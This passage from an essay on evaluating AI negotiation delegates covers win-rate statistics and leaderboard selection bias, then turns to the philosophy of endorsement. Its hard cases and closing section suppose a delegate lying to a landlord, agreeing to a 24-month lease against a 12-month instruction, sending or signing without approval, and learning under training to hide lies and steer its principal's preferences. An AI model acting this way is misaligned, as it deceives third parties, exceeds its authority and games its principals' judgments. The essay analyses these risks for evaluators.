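A computer finds the strengths that make these results most likely. With those strengths, each source's predicted number of wins equals its actual number: 114 for the human, 108 for the delegate and 78 for the second model. If the second model's strength is set to 0, the delegate's is about 0.41 and the human's about 0.49.

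If every comparison comes from a different principal, the human's lead of 0.08 has a 95% interval of about −0.24 to 0.40. The human's true win rate against the delegate could then be from 44% to 60%, so these results don't show that the human is better. The evidence for the delegate's lead over the second model is stronger, with a win rate between about 52% and 68%.

The statistical model can also estimate the result of a comparison that nobody made. If principals had never compared the human with the second AI model, the other two results would still have implied a win rate of about 62% for the human. This saves a lot of work when there are many sources, but it depends on assumptions that don't always hold.

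#### Ties

Some principals will have no preference between two deals. Suppose principals prefer the delegate's deal 50 times and the second model's deal 30 times, with 20 ties. The sign test drops the ties, so the delegate wins 50 of 80 comparisons, or 62.5%. Chatbot Arena has counted each tie as half a win, which would give 60%.

A third approach, from Rao and Kupper, assumes that people call a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. On these figures, it gives the delegate a strength of 0.42, compared with 0.41 if ties count as half-wins, so the choice hardly matters here. It can matter more with many sources. Ameli and colleagues found that models with one threshold for every pair predicted Chatbot Arena's ties with errors of more than 10%, and that letting the threshold vary between pairs greatly improved the fit.

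A tie may not mean that two sources are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties on sites like Chatbot Arena were about 1.37 times as likely for very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely for highly objective ones. Ties between deals may follow a similar pattern. If a landlord will negotiate only the rent, and only by $10, any two competent negotiators will bring back nearly the same lease. The evaluator should report the number of ties and check whether they cluster in negotiations where there was little to gain.

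#### The no-deal option as a fixed point

Adding 1 to every strength would not change any prediction, so the evaluator has to fix one of the strengths. Setting the second model's strength to 0 was arbitrary. If principals also compare each deal with the no-deal option, the evaluator can set that option's strength to 0 instead. The table shows two invented trials in which the strengths of the three sources differ by the same amounts as before.

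| | Strength, trial 1 | Preferred to no deal | Strength, trial 2 | Preferred to no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.94 | 72% | −0.41 | 40% |
| Delegate | 0.86 | 70% | −0.49 | 38% |
| Second model | 0.45 | 61% | −0.90 | 29% |
| No-deal option | 0 | | 0 | |

In both trials, principals prefer the delegate's deal to the second model's 60% of the time. But in the second trial, most principals would rather have had no agreement than any of these deals.

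The analysis gives the no-deal option the same fixed value for every principal, but in practice some have a better fallback than others. One tenant may have a cheap flat to stay in, while another has to leave theirs by the end of the month. The delegate's strength therefore depends partly on how many principals had a good fallback, and the evaluator should describe those fallbacks alongside the result.

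#### Several answers from one person

Ten answers from one principal contain less information than one answer from each of ten principals. Suppose 20 principals each make ten comparisons, and 12 always choose the delegate's deal while 8 always choose the other. The delegate's deal wins 120 of the 200 comparisons, or 60%. Because only 20 people took part, the correct interval is roughly 39% to 78%, which includes 50%. Treating the answers as if they came from 200 separate people would narrow the interval to 53% to 67% and wrongly suggest a clear win.

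Most people's answers won't be this uniform. A standard correction, clustered standard errors, measures how far each person's answers move together:

corrected error² = ordinary error² + (1 ÷ N²) × Σ (answer − average) × (other answer − average)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different answers by the same person. An answer counts as 1 if it favours the delegate's deal and 0 otherwise, and N is the total number of answers. In the example, the error rises from 3.5 percentage points to 11. Anthropic used errors of this kind for Project Deal's satisfaction ratings because each participant had rated several deals.

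Bowyer and colleagues found that the correction is unreliable in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the differences between groups directly. A simpler option is to calculate one figure per principal, such as the share of comparisons in which the principal chose the delegate's deal, and analyse those 20 figures.

Showing the same pairs twice can also reveal how many answers are careless. If 10% of answers are reversed at random, a true win rate of 70% will appear as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. The sources may still rank in the same order even when the differences between them shrink. Wu found something similar after training models to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, using data with some of the choices deliberately reversed. With 10% reversed, the models picked the preferred answer only 0.9 points less often than with none reversed, but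 the gap between the scores they gave good and bad answers shrank steadily as more choices were reversed.

#### Circular preferences

The Bradley-Terry model places every source on a single scale, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose the delegate beats the second model 60 to 40, the second model beats the human 60 to 40, and the human beats the delegate 60 to 40. The fitted strengths are all equal, so Bradley-Terry predicts 50 to 50 for every pair, which is wrong by ten points each time.

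Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each tenant ranks the deals consistently. One group of tenants might rank the delegate's deal first, the second model's second and the human's third. Another might rank them second model, human, delegate, and a third group human, delegate, second model. If the groups are the same size, two-thirds of tenants prefer the delegate's deal to the second model's, two-thirds prefer the second model's to the human's, and two-thirds prefer the human's to the delegate's. The evaluator should therefore always compare the predictions of the statistical model used to rank the deals with the actual results for each pair. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should report the table of pairwise results, because a single ranking would misrepresent the tenants' preferences.

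### A win rate depends on the rivals

In the example with 300 comparisons, the delegate won 108 of its 200 comparisons, or 54%. If the evaluator had replaced the second model with a crude program that the delegate beat 80 to 20, the delegate would have won 128 of 200, or 64%, without negotiating any better. Reporting that a delegate "wins 64% of blind comparisons" therefore means very little without saying what the alternatives were.

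Bradley-Terry strengths adjust for the quality of the rivals, but only if the comparisons stay similar. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Chatbot Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,000 contests among four AI models on two kinds of task. For example, one model had a 90% chance of beating another on the first task but only 20% on the second. Early contests mostly used the first task, and later ones shifted towards the second. When the researchers withdrew one model halfway through, the ranking of the other three changed because the old results no longer reflected the current tasks.

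A trial of delegates could go wrong in the same way if it moved from simple leases to complicated ones and one source dropped out before the change. The sources also need rivals in common. If one delegate negotiates only leases and another only used-car sales, and no third source has done both, there is no way to rank them against each other.

### Who loses, and how much

A win rate gives the same weight to a principal who slightly prefers the delegate's deal as to one who badly needed the alternative. The evaluator can measure how strong each person's preference is with the matching question described earlier, in which people state the change in rent that would make two leases equally good. In this invented trial, 100 tenants compare their delegate's lease with one from another model.

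| Tenants | Number | Preferred the delegate's lease | Average gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect to stay | 80 | 75 | $15 a month |
| May have to move | 20 | 2 | −$150 a month |
| All | 100 | 77 | −$18 a month |

The delegate wins 77% of the comparisons, but tenants are on average $18 a month worse off with its leases. Nearly all of the harm falls on the fifth of tenants who may have to move. The evaluator should choose such groups before seeing the answers, since anyone who tries enough groups afterwards will find one that looks badly served. Small groups also give wide intervals. The delegate wins 2 of the 20 comparisons in this group, which gives an interval of 3% to 30%. That is still enough to conclude that most tenants who may have to move prefer the other model's lease.

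Averages of money amounts can also mislead, because people find matching questions hard and a few extreme answers can dominate the mean. It helps to report the median and the share of principals who lose more than a stated amount, such as $100 a month. It also helps to give losses as a percentage of the price, because $50 a month matters more to someone paying $800 than to someone paying $4,000. The tenant in the running example would lose $50 a month, or about 2.6% of the rent, by getting the delegate's lease instead of C.

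Measuring each principal's loss against whichever deal they liked best makes a delegate look worse than it is. If four equally good sources produce leases whose value to the tenant has a standard deviation of $50 a month, the best of the four will be worth about $51 a month more than the average one. An average delegate would therefore appear to cost its principals $51 a month. Comparing the delegate with one named source at a time avoids this.

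Market prices can stand in for these amounts when nobody has asked a matching question, but they measure something narrower. In Project Deal, an Opus delegate's price advantage was about $2.50, a fifth of the median price. That figure doesn't include what a person lost by buying a second snowboard.

### Trying many delegates and publishing the best

A developer may test ten versions of a delegate and publish only the best result. Even if all ten are equally good, one will score too high by luck. The table shows the average best win rate when every version's true win rate is 50% and their results are independent.

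| Versions tried | 50 principals for each | 3,000 principals for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 51% |
| 10 | 61% | 51% |
| 27 | 64% | 52% |

The last row uses 27 because Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 models on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. The site let companies test several unreleased models at once without publishing every score. To see what effect this could have, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

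LMArena, which ran the site, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the identical copies' intervals overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. But a company that can pick the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. A 17-point gap corresponds to winning about 52.4% of votes instead of 50%.

The two sides also disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues' simulations give two figures that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes came in. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation did not separate finding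 a better version, which is a legitimate use of a test, from picking a lucky one.

That distinction is sound, and LMArena's figure looks plausible as an estimate of the effect of lucky noise alone. Both sides have an interest, since LMArena is defending its own site and several of the critics work for Cohere, whose models compete on it. But LMArena's reassurance depends on having thousands of votes for each model. In a test of delegates with 50 principals each, picking the best of ten adds 11 percentage points (first column of the table).

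Versions of the same delegate will usually resemble one another, so testing many and publishing only the best distorts the results less than if the versions were unrelated. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions require the same stricter significance threshold as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar their scores are. Because outsiders can't see the unpublished versions, Yang and Chen ask how many there could be before a published lead stopped being convincing. They also checked 394 claims that one model beat the next-ranked one on another leaderboard, which ranks models by their answers to test questions. Only three of those leads were statistically significant, even assuming there were no hidden versions.

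The remedy is to test the chosen version again with new principals and report only the new results. Suppose the top scorer among ten equally good delegates won 61% with its first 50 principals and then wins 50% with 200 new ones. Pooling the two would give 52%, which is still too high because the first result was partly luck. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions privately but marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including publication of every private score and a limit of perhaps three versions at a time.

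An evaluator can create the same bias with a single delegate by trying several ways to count ties or several sets of alternatives, then reporting the most flattering result. Writing down the analysis plan before collecting any answers prevents this.

### What a report of results must state

- The source of every deal, and the rule that produced the alternatives
- The number of principals, the number of answers from each, and how many people dropped out
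- The result that chance alone would give
- The win rate against each rival separately, with its interval and the number of ties
- How many principals preferred the no-deal option to the delegate's deal, and what that option was
- The median gain or loss in money, the share of principals with large losses, and the results for groups chosen in advance
- The blinding index
- How many delegates, versions and analyses the evaluator or developer tried, and whether the published figures come from new principals

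## What a preference among deals shows about endorsement

Even a clear result from a large trial shows only which deals people prefer, and a person can prefer a deal without endorsing it. Suppose the tenant had ranked the delegate's lease first instead of C. Four claims about that lease might then be true, and a blind comparison would support some much more strongly than others.

| Claim | Support from a blind comparison |
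|---|---|
| The tenant likes this lease best of those shown | Direct |
| The tenant finds it acceptable | Direct, if the tenant also ranks the no-deal option or says yes or no to each lease |
| The tenant would stand by it after reflection | Indirect, through several assumptions |
| The tenant accepts how the delegate obtained it | None, because the comparison hides this |

A tenant who endorses the lease would stand by it and accept how the delegate got it, but wouldn't have to like it best. The tenant in the original example put C first, though they might still have been content for the delegate to sign the other lease. So when a deal loses a comparison, that doesn't show that the principal rejects it.

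### From liking a lease to standing by it

To conclude that the tenant would stand by the lease they like best, the evaluator has to assume four things:

1. The tenant really has this preference, and the question didn't create it.
2. The tenant would rather have the lease than no deal.
3. The tenant understands what living under the lease would involve.
4. The tenant approves of the wishes that led them to choose it.

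Including the no-deal option tests whether the tenant would take the lease at all. A tenant who has to leave their flat on Friday might take any lease on the list, so their acceptance seems less meaningful. But people often stand by decisions they made under pressure, because those decisions were sensible in the circumstances. The tenant could stand by signing and still blame the delegate if it had wasted the three weeks before the deadline.

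#### Preferences that the question creates

People's preferences can depend heavily on how they are asked. *The Construction of Preference* describes an experiment at a Las Vegas casino in which the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had people choose between two bets. The first gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The second gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. Yet when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first bet put a higher price on the second.

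If these people had a settled preference, one of their two answers didn't reflect it, and it isn't obvious which. Economists who set out to discredit the result kept replicating it. It disappeared in experimental markets where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, got feedback, and were penalized heavily for inconsistency, but people don't rent flats under those conditions. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely describe a middle view that they attribute to most researchers. It holds that people construct preferences when a kind of choice is new to them and develop steadier ones with experience. On that view, a first-time tenant's ranking is less stable than that of a company that leases offices every year.

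However, a preference can be new and still be the tenant's own. A tenant who has never thought about lease length may read the term sheets, consider how likely they are to move, and settle on two years. They can defend that choice, but couldn't if they had picked the lease because it came first. Slovic accepts that quite different justifications for a decision can be legitimate if people have "thoughtfully derived" them. With Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory, he argued that people who design surveys about values should act as architects, helping respondents build a defensible answer, because respondents may not already have one.

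This reply gives the evaluator a lot of responsibility. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argues that when doctors inform patients and ask for their consent, they help construct the patients' preferences, so they must do it consciously and without dominating the patients. An evaluator who works for the delegate's developer has a reason to construct preferences that favour the delegate.

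A weaker version of the assumption therefore still holds. The tenant's preference can form when the question is asked, but it should rest on reasons they can give and stay the same when the evaluator asks in another way. Their explanation alone isn't enough, because people in the choice-blindness experiment readily defended answers they had rejected.

#### What the tenant doesn't know

Several philosophers, including Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, have held that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible, so getting what she wants would not be good for her. In Railton's version, her good depends on what her informed self would want her to want in her actual situation, rather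 than on the tastes of someone who knows far more than she does.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why informed wishes should have this authority. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. But if a person's wishes determine what is good for them, there is no separate fact that better-informed wishes could match more closely, so their actual wishes should have just as much authority.

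Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what each option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which testers cleanse the palate between flavours, vary the order, and may work double-blind. These precautions make sense even if nobody knows the right flavour beforehand. A blind comparison of leases takes similar precautions, and the evaluator doesn't have to assume that one lease is correct.

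But people in a tasting eat the ice cream, while the tenant only reads about the leases. Simulated hindsight can narrow this gap but not close it. No tenant will be fully informed, so it helps to look for the fact that would change their mind. If the tenant thinks there is a 2% chance of a job elsewhere and would switch to C only at 15%, their choice is fairly secure. If they think the chance is 12%, their choice could easily change.

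Mistakes about the terms are more serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that someone who authorises an act because they misunderstand what it amounts to has, in one sense, not authorised it. A tenant who chose the 24-month lease because they thought it allowed subletting, when it forbids it, has in that sense not authorised the actual lease.

Even a fully informed preference wouldn't settle whether the tenant endorses the deal. Brandt's and Railton's accounts concern what is good for a person, and people also care about things besides their own good. A tenant might turn down a lease that suited them perfectly because it would force out a neighbour.

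#### Approving of one's own reasons

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want that craving not to move them to act. Frankfurt called a desire about which desire should move one to act a second-order volition. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate the distinction with Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand it, but doesn't want to act on it. The doctor has a desire about a desire, but no second-order volition in favour of taking the drug.

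A tenant can be in a milder version of the addict's position. Suppose they choose the cheapest lease because they can't bear to spend an extra $40, a habit that has hurt them before and that they are trying to break. They prefer, accept and understand the lease, but wish they had decided on some other basis.

It is unclear why a tenant's wish about a wish should settle the question, since the tenant could have a further wish about that one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt answered that the series can stop when a person commits to a desire without reservation and sees no reason to keep deliberating. An evaluator could therefore ask one more question, such as "Is there anything about why you chose this lease that you wish hadn't mattered?" If the tenant has had time to think and says no, asking again would add little.

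The encyclopedia describes Edwina Barvosa-Carter's argument that ambivalence is unavoidable for many people, especially those who inherited conflicting values and traditions. A tenant torn between living near their parents and being free to leave may never feel wholehearted about any lease, but could still endorse one.

Frankfurt's account also has trouble with manipulation, because a hypnotist could implant the approval as well as the desire. Critics such as John Christman therefore look at how a person came to have the desire. This matters for delegates that interview their principals. If a delegate uses the first conversation to explain why long leases are sensible, the tenant may later prefer a long lease and approve of that preference. Hiding the source of each lease will not correct for the delegate's earlier influence.

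### Four hard cases

In the first hard case, every deal is bad. Each lease runs for three years, and the tenant expects to move within one. The tenant ranks the delegate's lease above those from the other sources but below having no deal, so the delegate should have come back without an agreement.

In another case, the tenant's favourite lease breaks an instruction. They had told the delegate to accept nothing longer than 12 months, and it agreed to 24. They may have changed their mind when they saw the prices, or forgotten why they set the limit. After the blind ranking, the evaluator can show them the instruction and ask whether they want to withdraw it. If they do, they can accept the lease, but the delegate still had no authority to agree to it. The next tenant who sets a 12-month limit may mean it. A good result doesn't excuse a breach of the duties that *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*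 tests, so the evaluator should record both a win on the terms and a breach of authority.

The delegate might also have won by lying. Suppose it falsely told the landlord that the tenant had another offer at $1,900, and the landlord cut the rent from $1,990 to $1,950. The term sheet is accurate and the tenant's preference is genuine, but the $40 reduction that decided the comparison came from the lie. A good price doesn't signal misconduct, since in the PRESENT test the agents' misconduct towards their own users was unrelated to their payoffs. Once the tenant learns of the lie, they may prefer to pay $1,990. If they don't mind it, they accept how the delegate got the lease, but the landlord has still been cheated, and asking tenants can't settle whether that was acceptable.

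Finally, the tenant may be delighted with the lease and still object that the delegate signed it without asking. They would have signed the same lease themselves, but would never have let anyone else sign it for them.

### Whether people care how a deal is made

A small experiment suggests that this last reaction is common. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages from the user's computer. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

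| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky, and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review, because they might have wanted to add or remove something. Pochampally and colleagues call it delegation regret when people accept the quality of what the agent did but regret that it acted without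 their approval.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the dissatisfaction was about authorisation, not quality. That is probably too simple, since the email also had the lowest score for success, and asking people about risk encourages them to name one. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, with a single agent that happened to send emails without a preview. But the gap between 4.65 and the other scores for asking first is very large. High stakes alone can't explain it, because the students were much more relaxed about the assignment check, which was designed as the task with the most at stake. The agent gave advice in that task and left the next step to the student.

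Signing a lease is like sending the email, because it commits the tenant to another person and is hard to undo. Comparing the deals before anyone signs gives the tenant the preview that the students wanted. If the delegate has already signed, the evaluator should ask separately whether the tenant would have allowed that, because a ranking of the terms won't show it.

People may also want to take part for its own sake. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people in the United States help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person went through three processes in random order, with a randomly chosen topic for each. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that represented invented people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in such a discussion. In the third, a single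 AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone, using their interview and four invented ones.

On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for speaking directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants also rated how fair and ethical each process was (procedural justice). Speaking directly scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than the single AI, and being represented scored 0.25 higher. The difference between the two discussions was not significant (interval −0.01 to 0.12).

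People can consider an agent's process about as fair as taking part themselves and still prefer to take part. Poor representation doesn't seem to explain this preference, since participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, and their answers on this explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction. Some comments suggest another reason. One person felt they had "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

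Anthis and colleagues emphasise that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, which matches the results of their satisfaction questionnaire (0.26 ÷ 0.38). When participants compared the three processes directly, the agents closed only about 58% of the gap (0.33 ÷ 0.57). These figures may not carry over to leases, because nobody had to live with the budgets and the other speakers were all AI. But a tenant, too, could be entirely happy with the lease a delegate negotiated and with how the delegate behaved, and still have preferred to negotiate in person.

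Some researchers define good representation in a way that leaves all of this out. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models to stand in for individuals in group discussions. They judge a representative by

discrepancy = difference between expected payoffs with the real person and with the representative

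and take the largest discrepancy across the decision procedures and payoffs they are considering. A representative can therefore behave quite differently from the person, as long as the expected payoffs are the same. This makes sense for simulating a discussion. As a test of delegates, it would give a perfect score to one that lied its way to the same lease the tenant would have negotiated honestly.

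An evaluator could fix this by treating the record of the negotiation as part of the outcome. But they would then need to know how much the tenant minds a lie or an unauthorised signature, which few tenants could quantify. It is easier to show the tenant the record after the blind comparison and ask whether they accept what the delegate did.

### When the earlier and later judgments differ

The tenant may endorse the delegate's lease in May and reject it in November. If the tenant's wishes have changed and the second answer isn't just noise, the evaluator has to decide which answer counts.

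People's wishes may change quickly. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some of that change is probably inconsistency in how people answer, which the experiment couldn't measure because no group answered twice without a discussion in between. But the difference between the two figures (p = 0.004) suggests that taking part changed people's minds more than being represented did.

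The tenant knows more by the time of the later judgment, but the lease may have shaped that judgment. A tenant who couldn't leave for two years may have come to believe that they never wanted to. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that when preferences change over time, an AI system that follows a snapshot of them may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. This warning applies to the November snapshot as much as to the one from May.

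It seems best to choose between the tenant's earlier and later answers based on what the answer will be used for. To judge the delegate's work, the evaluator should use the earlier answer, corrected for anything the delegate could have found out at the time, since it couldn't have acted on wishes the tenant hadn't formed. To decide what to do next, such as whether to renew the lease or pay to end it, the tenant should normally follow the later answer, because they have to live with the decision.

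Either answer loses its authority if it came from a false belief or from pressure by the delegate. A change of plan is a stronger reason to follow the later answer than a passing mood. Some theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tie a person's point of view to the long-term plans that connect their earlier and later selves. If the tenant took a two-year lease to finish a degree and wants to leave after one bad week, the original plan is probably the better guide, unless they have given up the degree.

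### What a delegate would learn from winning comparisons

A developer could use the answers to train a delegate, rewarding it whenever a principal prefers its deal. Some of the lessons would be useful. For example, the delegate might learn to ask about flexibility before bargaining. Several side effects also seem likely, but these are predictions, since no published study seems to have trained a delegate this way.

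The delegate would learn to improve the terms that principals notice. If tenants look at the rent first and skim the penalties, its deals could be chosen more often if it accepted harsher penalties in return for a lower rent. It would also have no reason to avoid lies that a term sheet doesn't reveal.

A delegate could also win a blind comparison by changing what its principal wants. *Constructive Alignment* points out that when people form preferences by interacting with a system, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to satisfy. For example, a delegate good at getting long leases could mention in its opening interview that most tenants value the security of two years. The tenant would then favour the delegate's lease even in a perfectly blind comparison.

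Training might also reward pushiness. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people. Agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative moved the group's budget closer to what their own person wanted. In the experiment with real people, those with a less cooperative agent were also keener than average to be represented rather than speak for themselves. If every delegate became pushier, most of the advantage would disappear, and everyone would have to deal with more stubborn agents.

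The evaluator's wording would influence the delegate too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studied the human feedback that developers use to train AI systems. Changing only the question shifted the preferences people expressed and improved what the algorithm learned from them, although the effect depended on the setting. The researchers were trying to improve the feedback, but a poor question could make it worse. If the evaluator asked "Which is the best deal?", the delegate might learn to get impressive discounts on leases that tenants didn't want to live under.

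Some of these problems have partial remedies. Someone other than the delegate can conduct the opening interview, and the developer can count it as a loss when the principal prefers no deal. To discourage lying, the developer can audit some of the negotiations and penalise any lies. If a win earns one point, lying stops being worthwhile when

penalty > increase in the chance of winning ÷ chance of being caught

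Suppose a lie raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and the developer audits one negotiation in 20. If the auditors recognise every lie, the penalty has to be more than 0.10 ÷ 0.05, or 2 points, to deter lying. If they recognise only half, it has to be more than 4. A higher penalty can make up for infrequent audits, but not for a kind of lie that auditors never recognise. Training would favour that kind.
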